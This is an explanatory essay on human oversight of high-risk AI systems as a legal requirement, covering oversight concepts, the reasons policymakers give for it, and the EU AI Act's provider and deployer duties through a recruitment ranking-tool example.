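# Meaningful Human Oversight of AI Systems as a Legal Requirement

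## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person assigned by an organisation, the overseer, monitors the system and intervenes in it to reduce the risks of its use. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, requires this oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Even before the AI Act, data protection law limited the decisions that organisations could leave to a machine alone.

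Different disciplines use the vocabulary of oversight loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of "human in the loop". Computer scientists apply the phrase both to an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly asks to label difficult training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. The learning process stops without the annotator, while the hiring process may run for years without the manager doing anything.

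### A recruiter and a ranking tool

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. An employer receives far more applications than its staff can study, so it buys a tool that ranks each applicant against the others for the same job. A recruiter reviews 200 rankings a day, one applicant at a time, and decides who gets an interview. Over an eight-hour day with no breaks, that is two minutes and 24 seconds per applicant.

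The provider is the company that developed the tool, or had it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the employer that uses the tool. Each controls part of what the recruiter can do. The provider chose the data the tool learned from and designed the screen that shows the rankings. The employer set the quota of 200 and decides what happens to a recruiter who often disagrees with the tool.

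The tool is a decision-support system because it ranks applicants and the recruiter formally decides. If the employer let the tool send a rejection to everyone below a certain rank, each rejection would be an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a system makes without meaningful human involvement.

Keeping the recruiter does not by itself prevent this, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system produces a recommendation through several automated steps, such as selecting the relevant data and drawing inferences from them. If the person then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the whole process is effectively automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation", and the EDPS advises deployers to presume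 automation wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This suggests that they deferred to it but does not prove it, because officers who thought hard about every suspect would also often agree with an accurate tool.

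The recruiter overrides the tool by rejecting or reversing a ranking, for instance by inviting an applicant whom the tool had put near the bottom. Reviewers can err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when the recruiter sees a low rank and never opens the application. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when following it would give better results. A recruiter who has seen the tool rank one excellent candidate near the bottom may stop trusting it and rely on instinct, even though this leads to worse choices. The number of overrides alone is therefore weak evidence of how well someone is reviewing. A recruiter who overrides none of the 200 rankings may be inattentive, or the tool may have made no errors that day. To tell the difference, someone has to know independently which rankings were wrong.

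### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The idea of a human in the loop comes from engineering. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, traces it to American work on aviation safety after the Second World War, in which researchers studied which tasks to automate and which to leave to people. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of 11 statements comparing the two. According to the list, people are better at perception, judgment, improvisation and long-term memory, while machines are better at speed, power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Koulu objects that EU policy on AI inherited this division of labour but not the later research on how poorly people supervise automated systems.

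Policy documents now distinguish three positions. A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect without them. In hiring, for example, no applicant would hear anything until the recruiter clicks to confirm the decision. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can intervene. The hiring tool would send out invitations and rejections, and the recruiter would watch on a screen and could stop any of them.

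People are in command if they decide whether and how anyone uses the system. The phrase "in command" comes from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of employers', workers' and civil society representatives that advises the EU institutions. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, its rapporteur Catelijne Muller explained that people should govern "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", as well as having technical control. This includes deciding which tasks to hand over and whether they want a machine to make medical decisions.

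Command differs from the other two positions because it concerns whether to use the system at all. The recruiter, who is in the loop 200 times a day, has no say in whether the employer should rank applicants by machine. The directors who bought the tool do, but they may never see a ranking. An employer can therefore have a person in the loop for every decision without anyone in command seriously considering whether to use the tool, or have directors who thought carefully about the purchase but then left the tool to run unwatched.

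### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux think the spatial metaphor hides the most important difference. They illustrate this with a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. On the scale, this is one more step of the same kind, but the person's causal role changes completely, because doing nothing blocks the suggestion at level 5 and lets it proceed at level 6.

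Baum and Laux distinguish two kinds of human involvement in a decision process. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They propose using "in the loop" only for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" only for corrective involvement. Suppose the recruiter falls ill at noon with half of the day's rankings unreviewed. If the recruiter's involvement is constitutive, the remaining 100 applicants have to wait, but if it is corrective, they receive whatever answer the tool gives them.

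Which description fits depends on the decision. The recruiter may be a gate for interviews but have no part when the tool discards incomplete applications before ranking the rest. A statement that "a human is in the loop" of the hiring system is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the decision.

Corrective involvement also varies in its timing. It is synchronous when the person can act before a decision takes effect, even if the delay is long, as when a recruiter can still withdraw rejections that sit in an outbox overnight. It is asynchronous when the person reviews past decisions, say in a monthly audit, and can only improve future ones. It is anticipatory when people set limits in advance and revise them with experience, such as a rule against marking applicants down for a career break. Only synchronous involvement can protect the applicant currently being assessed from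 a wrong decision, and the EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight for much the same reason.

This explains how someone can be in the loop and oversee nothing. Imagine that the recruiter, pressed for time, clicks "approve" 200 times without reading. Each click is causally necessary, since the applicant would get no answer without it, but it has no influence on what the answer is. A few lines of code that pressed the same button would produce the same outcomes. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and to intervene where necessary so as to reduce the risks substantially. The recruiter does not meet this standard, but someone on the loop who watches attentively and lets every decision pass can meet it, because that person would have stopped a bad one.

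Baum and Laux hold that oversight is corrective by definition, so being a necessary part of a process does not by itself make someone its overseer. This can seem artificial, because a recruiter who reads every application and refuses the bad rankings is surely overseeing the tool, and has the chance to do so because the process requires their approval. The definition allows for this case, since one person can be both a necessary part of the process and its overseer. But Baum and Laux consider the combination a hazard, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving is badly placed to judge it from outside. They suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or designing the tool to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Their proposal is conceptual and no experiment supports it, but one can accept their warning about combining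 the roles without accepting their definition.

It also matters where the recruiter's judgment comes from. Baum and Laux call it complementary intelligence when the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means, and hybrid intelligence when the judgment could not have had the same content without the system. A recruiter who reads the application before looking at the rank is a fairly clear case of complementary intelligence. After two years with the tool, the same recruiter may have come to judge candidates by the standards built into it, and will then apply those standards even when overriding it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has changed in this way through long use of an early-warning system. The clinician keeps full power to intervene but has lost some of the independence that made intervening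 valuable.

### "Meaningful" and "effective"

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as something people do deliberately, with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks" that arise when an AI system is used for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The definition came out of a 2025 meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

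Human oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign it and train people for it. A colleague who happens to notice an odd ranking is therefore not an overseer. Oversight is often distributed across several people and levels of an organisation. Monitoring means observing the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the process, referring a case to someone more senior or having the system retrained. It requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.

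The fifth term, "effective", means that oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over where the system reaches its limits, as when the tool cannot process a foreign diploma. Error detection requires the recruiter to notice that a plausible-looking ranking is wrong. Synergy requires the recruiter to override wrong rankings and leave right ones alone, well enough that recruiter and tool together choose better than either would separately. The definition does not specify how much risk reduction is "sufficient". Baum and Laux, whose own definition uses "substantially" instead, admit that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

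The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight, which legal writing often conflates. Oversight is meaningful if a person is actively involved in a way that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and the organisation has empowered and positioned that person to monitor the system in substance rather than as a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Oversight is effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", above all by preventing or mitigating harm and promoting fairness. The EDPS offers these as working definitions and disclaims any legal interpretation.

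As worded, "meaningful" and "effective" overlap, because improving the quality of decisions is already an effect on outcomes. The distinction is more useful if "meaningful" describes the person's participation, that is, whether they can change the decision and really consider it, and "effective" describes what happens to the people affected. Oversight can then be meaningful but not effective, as when a recruiter with ample time and authority weighs every application conscientiously but misses the same errors each day. It can also be effective but not meaningful, as when a technician prevents a good deal of harm by shutting the tool down whenever an error alarm sounds, without considering any applicant.

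### Where the requirement came from

The legal requirement is older than the systems it now applies to. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the French data law of 1978, barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis of a decision, and everyone gained the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. Few countries followed until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, whose Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated evaluation of, for instance, their performance at work or creditworthiness. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, finds two worries in the European Commission's explanations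 of its drafts. One was that people would lose all influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow". The other was what is known as automation bias, though the Commission did not use the term. The machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Bygrave therefore read "solely" to include decisions made in a person's name that nobody actively assessed. The right remains in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

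The adjective "meaningful" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where, as Baum and Laux note, the difference between in and on the loop bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre wrote a primer on "meaningful human control" of weapons in 2015. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that such control requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and its actions to be traceable to a person who understands it. The EESC had called for human command over civilian AI in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* of 31 May 2017. When the Commission announced an expert group on AI in March 2018, Muller presented the EESC's view in EU Reporter, saying that the plan fully took up the committee's requests. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines used all three phrases, in the loop, on the loop and in command, and the preamble of the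 AI Act refers to those guidelines.

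## Why do policymakers treat human oversight as indispensable?

Policymakers give four main reasons for requiring human oversight. People can catch errors that testing missed, a machine cannot be held accountable for a decision, a person can consider circumstances that the system was not designed to take into account, and nobody should be subject to a decision made by a machine alone. Official documents often combine these reasons. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which its expert group drafted, treto "human agency and oversight" as a single requirement that covers informed choice, fundamental rights and control of the system. It is useful to separate the reasons because each requires something different of the overseer and faces different objections.

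### Catching the errors that remain

No test can cover every situation a system will face, so some errors remain when a deployer starts using it. In recruitment, medicine or policing, these errors can do serious harm. High-risk systems therefore need a person watching them who can notice some of the errors and step in before anyone suffers.

The premise that some errors will remain is hard to dispute, because systems that learn from data work with probabilities. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) notes that with such methods "residual uncertainties always remain". The council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, adds that reducing one kind of error can increase another. If the employer in the hiring example lowers the rank required for an interview, it will miss fewer good applicants but invite more unsuitable ones. The council wants people to decide how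 much uncertainty is acceptable, which is a different task from catching individual errors.

The Commission's expert group treated oversight and testing as partial substitutes. In a passage Koulu quotes, the group wrote that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it requires.

Muller, the former EESC rapporteur, wrote *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (2020) for a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The report extends the argument from single errors to breakdowns, which can spread widely when a few central systems replace many separate decision-makers. Stock markets have already had "flash crashes", in which trading programs interact faster than people can follow. Muller recommends distributing such decisions and building human oversight into the process, but also warns that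 people lose skills as machines take over their work, so few may remain who can react when a system fails. This weakens the case for relying on oversight, because the longer a system runs well, the less practice its overseers get at handling failures.

The main objection is that people are badly suited to overseeing AI. Koulu cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks usually include monitoring the machine and taking over from it, which people do poorly. The errors that survive testing are also the ones the developers missed, even though they had far more time than a recruiter has for each applicant. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) see a contradiction in using AI for tasks that machines do better, such as finding patterns in huge amounts of data, when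 the law then requires people to check the results.

Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless report that, from a regulator's point of view, an extra safeguard seems preferable to none. This holds only if the reviewer prevents more errors than they add. Suppose that 10 of the recruiter's 200 rankings are wrong. The recruiter corrects three of these but also overturns four of the 190 that were right, leaving 11 errors instead of 10. Oversight can also reduce safety if a provider uses it as an excuse to test less. A better argument for oversight is that reviewers can improve. Corrêa and colleagues cite work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker on the factors that help people detect errors. A later section covers experiments that test whether reviewers do well enough.

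### Someone who can answer for the decision

When a decision wrongs someone, somebody must be accountable for it. Accountability requires acting intentionally and being able to make amends or suffer consequences. A machine meets neither condition, so a person must be accountable for the decision.

The German Ethics Council defends these premises. It reserves "action" for conduct that is purposive, intentional and controlled, and holds that machines have no intentions. It argues that holding a machine responsible would require recognising it as a person, which it considers inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future. It analyses responsibility as a relation between five things: who is responsible, to whom, before what authority, for what, and under which norm. For example, the recruiter might be responsible to an applicant, before a court, for a rejection, under equality law. If the ranking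 tool took the recruiter's place, the court could not order it to pay compensation, and the threat of such an order would not make it more careful. Corrêa and colleagues make the same point, noting that liability exists to repair harm and to deter people from causing it.

The council concludes that every technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is "both capable of and obligated to assume responsibility for that decision". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes a similar position. Its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) calls on states to ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal liability for AI systems to humans, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit.

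But the premises show only that some human must be responsible, and that person need not be the one using the tool. The directors who bought it or the engineers who built it could also be responsible. The German Ethics Council accepts this and assigns responsibility to the people behind a system "in different roles", including through institutions.

An overseer may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Likewise, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

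Koulu summarises the two accidents that Elish uses as evidence. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room led operators to believe that it had closed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, let the plane stall. Elish argues that official accounts blamed human error in both cases, although the design of the systems and their interaction with the operators also contributed. Aviation certification standards encouraged such blame by counting only mechanical failure against the machine, so when pilot and automation shared control, only the pilot could be at fault.

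The same could happen to the recruiter. Suppose the tool marks down everyone with a foreign diploma, and a rejected applicant sues. The provider chose the data and the employer set the quota of 200 a day, but the recruiter's name is on the rejection. Corrêa and colleagues see this danger in the AI Act, under which the provider identifies the technical oversight measures, often without knowing how the deployer will use the system. The Act also says little about how the deployer should organise oversight. The appointed overseers, whom Corrêa and colleagues call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", may then bear the burden.

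Defenders of the argument can reply that a moral crumple zone arises when an organisation assigns responsibility without power, whereas the German Ethics Council demands both together. Officials usually have to justify departing from a system's recommendation. To make their responsibility real, the council wants public authorities to consider requiring them to justify following it instead. This would record the official's own reasoning, but it would also use up much of the time the system was supposed to save. The reply also does not show that an overseer is the best person to answer for a decision. Liability rules, which a later section discusses as an alternative, can make a company pay compensation even if nobody reviewed the decision.

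### Hearing the individual case

A system that learns from past cases assesses people by their resemblance to others. A pattern that holds for most members of a group may not hold for one of them, and the data may not include the facts that make that person different. A human can discover these facts and respond to them, so a human should take part in decisions that seriously affect someone's life.

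The German Ethics Council explains that sorting people into cohorts, or groups who share a combination of characteristics, can improve predictions overall and still fail individuals whom the predictions do not fit. The council therefore wants case-by-case decisions to remain an option, and asks public authorities to consider the individual case more closely the more a decision affects someone's legal position. In Muller's example from policing, a predictive system may flag a man because his address, income, debts and friends resemble those of past suspects. These similarities do not show that he has done anything, but the law requires reasonable suspicion of the particular person.

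Corrêa and colleagues add empathy, which they define as the ability to understand and react to other people's emotions and circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly in exams, learns that the student is caring for younger siblings, and extends their deadlines. A system that used only the marks would have penalised the student for circumstances at home.

The German Ethics Council also argues that people who work out their needs with a social worker can come to feel capable of changing their situation. People lose this experience when a system calculates their needs from a file, even if the calculation is correct. The council mentions AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts a person's chances of returning to work, which critics accused of putting budget restraint ahead of individual need.

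But discretion is not always fair. The teacher may never ask a quieter student with the same problem, and many people sympathise more easily with someone who resembles them or tells their story well. Strict rules at least treat both students alike. Corrêa and colleagues accept that fairness includes consistent standards, and the council says that algorithms can give intuitive judgments a firmer basis and reveal human prejudice.

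Technology has also weakened the premise about missing facts. A language model can now read a cover letter, ask an applicant about a gap in employment and take the answer into account. The council responds that a machine that simulates empathy is still not a personal counterpart. This is a claim that people are owed the attention of another person, which belongs to the argument from dignity rather than the one about missing facts.

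Employers can answer much of the objection about favouritism while still treating applicants as individuals. An employer could let the tool rank everyone, invite every applicant to explain unusual circumstances, and have recruiters record their reasons for each exception so that a colleague can check for bias. This requires contact with applicants, because even an empathetic recruiter who sees only the application and the rank will not learn that someone stopped working to look after a dying parent.

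### Not being judged by a machine alone

People direct their own lives and can give reasons and respond to them. A serious judgment about a person should come from someone who can recognise this in them. A machine cannot, and sorts people as if they were objects. It is therefore wrong to subject people to a machine's verdict alone, even if the verdict is correct.

The German Ethics Council writes that when software decides who receives social services, people become "the objects" of its decisions, while the system becomes the subject. The council's main standard is human authorship, people's capacity to originate their own actions and guide them by principles they have set themselves. Its chair, Alena Buyx, said in a council press release that "AI must not be used to replace people." The Commission's expert group wrote that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination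 over themselves". Muller goes further and proposes a new human right to "human autonomy, agency and oversight over AI", though this was a personal view, not the Council of Europe's position.

International organisations outside Europe's institutions also connect oversight with dignity. A summary in the United Nations' digital library describes the protection of human rights and dignity as the cornerstone of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, and mentions human oversight in the same sentence. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the *Recommendation* also holds that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed a capacity for human determination among the safeguards in its 2019 AI principles.

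It is not obvious whose autonomy oversight protects. Koulu observes that the expert group mostly had the system's user in mind. In the hiring example, the user is the recruiter, and the power to override the system protects the recruiter's freedom to decide. The applicant is subject to someone else's decision either way, and human bureaucracies can also treat people as files. Some applicants might prefer the machine, for instance because they expect a recruiter to dislike their accent. Respecting their autonomy would seem to mean letting them choose whether a person or a machine assesses them.

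The best argument for human oversight is that a person can be persuaded. A job applicant can argue with a human recruiter, appeal to fairness and expect an answer, and so takes part in the decision. Koulu cites two scholars who develop this idea. John Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in and understand them. Mireille Hildebrandt wants people to be able to contest automated decisions, to protect what is "incomputable" about each person.

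This reply supports a right to reach a human and contest the result more than it supports constant monitoring. The Commission considered both in its 2020 white paper, which, as Muller notes, set out possible elements of a law on AI. Under one option, a system's rejection of a social security claim would take effect only after a person approved it. Under another, a system could reject a credit card application immediately, provided a person could review the rejection afterwards.

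### If overseers perform badly

The argument from residual risk depends entirely on human oversight reducing errors, so it would fail if a recruiter working with the ranking tool made as many mistakes as the tool alone.

The accountability argument would be weaker. Blaming the recruiter for errors that nobody in that position could have spotted would be unfair, and the threat of blame would not prevent those errors. But applicants would still have someone who was obliged to explain the decision and could take a complaint to the people with power over the tool.

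The arguments from individual treatment and from dignity would largely hold even if human reviewers were poor at detecting statistical errors. A manager doesn't need that skill to give a bereaved employee more time, and dignity depends on who makes the decision and how, not only on how often it is right. But neither argument can justify a recruiter approving rankings without reading them. The system then makes the decision under the recruiter's name, which may be worse than open automation because it hides from the applicant how the decision was made.

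If involving a person makes decisions less accurate, protecting dignity also means accepting more mistakes. Someone might reasonably accept a few more mistakes in hiring so that a human judges the applicants, but far fewer people would accept more missed tumours so that a human reads the scans. The German Ethics Council seems to recognise this. It recommends that all relevant groups of patients have access to a medical AI application when careful studies show it to be superior to conventional treatment. The argument from dignity is thus strongest when the decision is a judgment of a person, as in hiring or sentencing, and weaker when the task is to detect a disease.

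### The purpose named in the AI Act

Corrêa and colleagues found that the AI Act gives oversight a different purpose from much of the earlier discussion. Legal scholars often describe that purpose as human autonomy, as did the expert group's guidelines. Under Article 14(2), oversight should instead prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators thus based the requirement on the argument that depends most on how well overseers perform.

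The Act still reflects the other arguments. Its preamble summarises the expert group's guidelines, which connect human agency and oversight with dignity and personal autonomy, although a preamble imposes no obligations. The reference to fundamental rights also leaves room for wider aims. Corrêa and colleagues reason that freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so oversight under the Act must also aim to counter bias. The same reasoning could apply to human dignity, which the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. However, Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports non-discrimination, accountability and empathy, the three aims they studied.

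In 2020, Koulu was already sceptical of the reasons EU policymakers gave for human oversight. Koulu used a method from the political theorist Carol Bacchi to study the Commission's 2018 strategy on AI, the 2019 guidelines and a Commission communication that followed them. The method starts from the solution a policy proposes and works backwards to the problem it takes for granted. If the solution is a human overseer, the implied problem is a machine that could escape human control.

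In the documents, AI systems "take actions" and may deceive or manipulate people, while the developers who build them and the organisations that profit from them hardly appear. Humans appear mainly as abstractions, either the person in control or the person whose autonomy is at risk. Koulu found no discussion of whether overseers could do the job, what expertise they would need or when they should intervene. The strategy also leaves out fields of law that could address the same harms, such as competition law.

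Koulu infers that human oversight serves to make automated decisions seem legitimate as well as to control them. Legal systems have traditionally justified decisions by tracing them to human agents, and a human in the loop makes it look as if a person decided, even if that person changes nothing. Oversight is also politically convenient, because creating a right to human review is much easier than debating who holds power over the technology and who benefits from it.

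A close reading of three documents can establish what their drafters left out, but not why. Legitimacy is also more than a pretence if people have good reason to want a human decision-maker, as the arguments from individual treatment and dignity suggest. The AI Act has since filled one gap that Koulu identified, by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. Koulu's more serious concern remains. If an overseer's presence persuades the public to accept a system it would otherwise reject, and the overseer cannot prevent the harm, the requirement leaves people worse protected than if they had known that nobody was effectively in control.

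## What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to assign suitable people to do so. Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed both to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the ranking tool in the hiring example, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

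An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes exam marking, credit scoring and the examination of asylum claims. Annex III also lists recruitment systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the ranking tool.

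### What the provider must build

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 begins by requiring providers to develop high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them throughout their use. A tool that ranked job applicants but showed only their names and ranks, with no way to open the applications, would fail this requirement however conscientious the recruiter was.

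Human oversight under paragraph 2 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute). Suppose the provider's instructions tell recruiters to read every application, but the provider knows that its customers set quotas that make this impossible. Approving rankings without reading the applications would then arguably be foreseeable misuse, and the provider would have to account for it in the system's design.

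The same paragraph emphasizes risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is an additional requirement, so a provider cannot rely on the recruiter's vigilance instead of testing.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that hides the rank until the recruiter has opened the application. A measure for the deployer might be a limit on how many rankings one person reviews in a day, which only the employer can enforce. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before it sells the tool.

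### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter overseeing a tool that ranks applicants would need to know, for instance, that the provider had tested it on very few foreign diplomas. Monitoring is harder, because the recruiter sees one applicant at a time. If the tool lowers the ranking of everyone from a particular university, each ranking may look normal on its own, and the recruiter may notice the problem only if the screen also shows results across many applicants.

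Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requires only awareness, so a banner warning that rankings may be wrong could perhaps satisfy it, even though a recruiter who knows about the bias can still give in to it.

The recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly. They need to understand that a rank compares applicants with each other and doesn't measure whether someone could do the job. An applicant who ranks 40th out of 50 for one job may be suitable for it if the others were strong, and might rank third for another job.

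Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter therefore needs a control for inviting a low-ranked applicant, and the option not to use the tool for a job so unusual that past hiring offers no guide. This requirement concerns what the software permits. If an employer reprimands recruiters for overriding the tool, that falls under the deployer's duties in Article 26.

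Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. If the hiring tool sends rejections automatically, a safe state would be one in which no pending rejections go out and no applications are lost. A recruiter who discovers that the tool has been misreading employment dates could then stop it before the next batch.

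Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply a tool that makes the five abilities possible. It places no duty on the recruiter personally, so a recruiter who never uses those abilities does not breach it.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If a stadium lawfully used such a system to identify banned fans, for example, two members of staff would each have to confirm a match before anyone turned the spectator away.

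The value of the second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. But two people who study the same blurred image of two similar faces will often make the same mistake, which makes the second check much less useful.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if an EU or national law establishes that it is disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception removes the extra check where an error may do a person the most harm. Even then, the rest of Article 14 continues to apply, and Article 26 forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

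### What the deployer must do

In the instructions for use, the provider passes on what it knows about overseeing the system. Under Article 13, these must describe the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. "When appropriate", they must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the provider leaves out the weak results for foreign diplomas, the recruiter will probably never learn of them.

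Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a temporary worker lacks the authority if they need a manager's signature to invite an applicant, and lacks the training if they have never seen the instructions. The training requirement has mattered more since July 2026, when the EU weakened a broader rule that all providers and deployers must ensure their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now need only take measures to support its development.

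Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the tool, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

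Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the ranking tool would have to make the assessment and report the results to the authority, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny of public deployers. The provider's duties, by contrast, are uniform across the EU so that AI products can circulate freely.

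### Explanations and fines

A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any high-risk system in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant has this right even if a recruiter made the final choice, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

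Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a fresh review by a person, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the article will probably have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work but does not have to decide the individual case.

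Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an employer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

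The provisions that carry this maximum include Article 26 but not Articles 27 or 86. Member states must set their own penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for refusing an explanation may vary by country. The exception is systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine the operators of these systems up to the same maximum for any infringement.

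### A way out through human review

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies if the system meets any of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
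- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they suit a job fits this definition, so the ranking tool stays high-risk no matter how carefully the recruiter reviews its output.

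A tool that condenses each application into a paragraph, without scoring anyone, is harder to classify. The provider could argue that this is preparation for the recruiter's decision. But a recruiter with less than two and a half minutes per applicant may read nothing else, and an applicant could then lose an interview because the summary left out a qualification. Whether the tool "materially influences" decisions depends on working conditions at the employer, but the provider has to judge this before it sells the tool.

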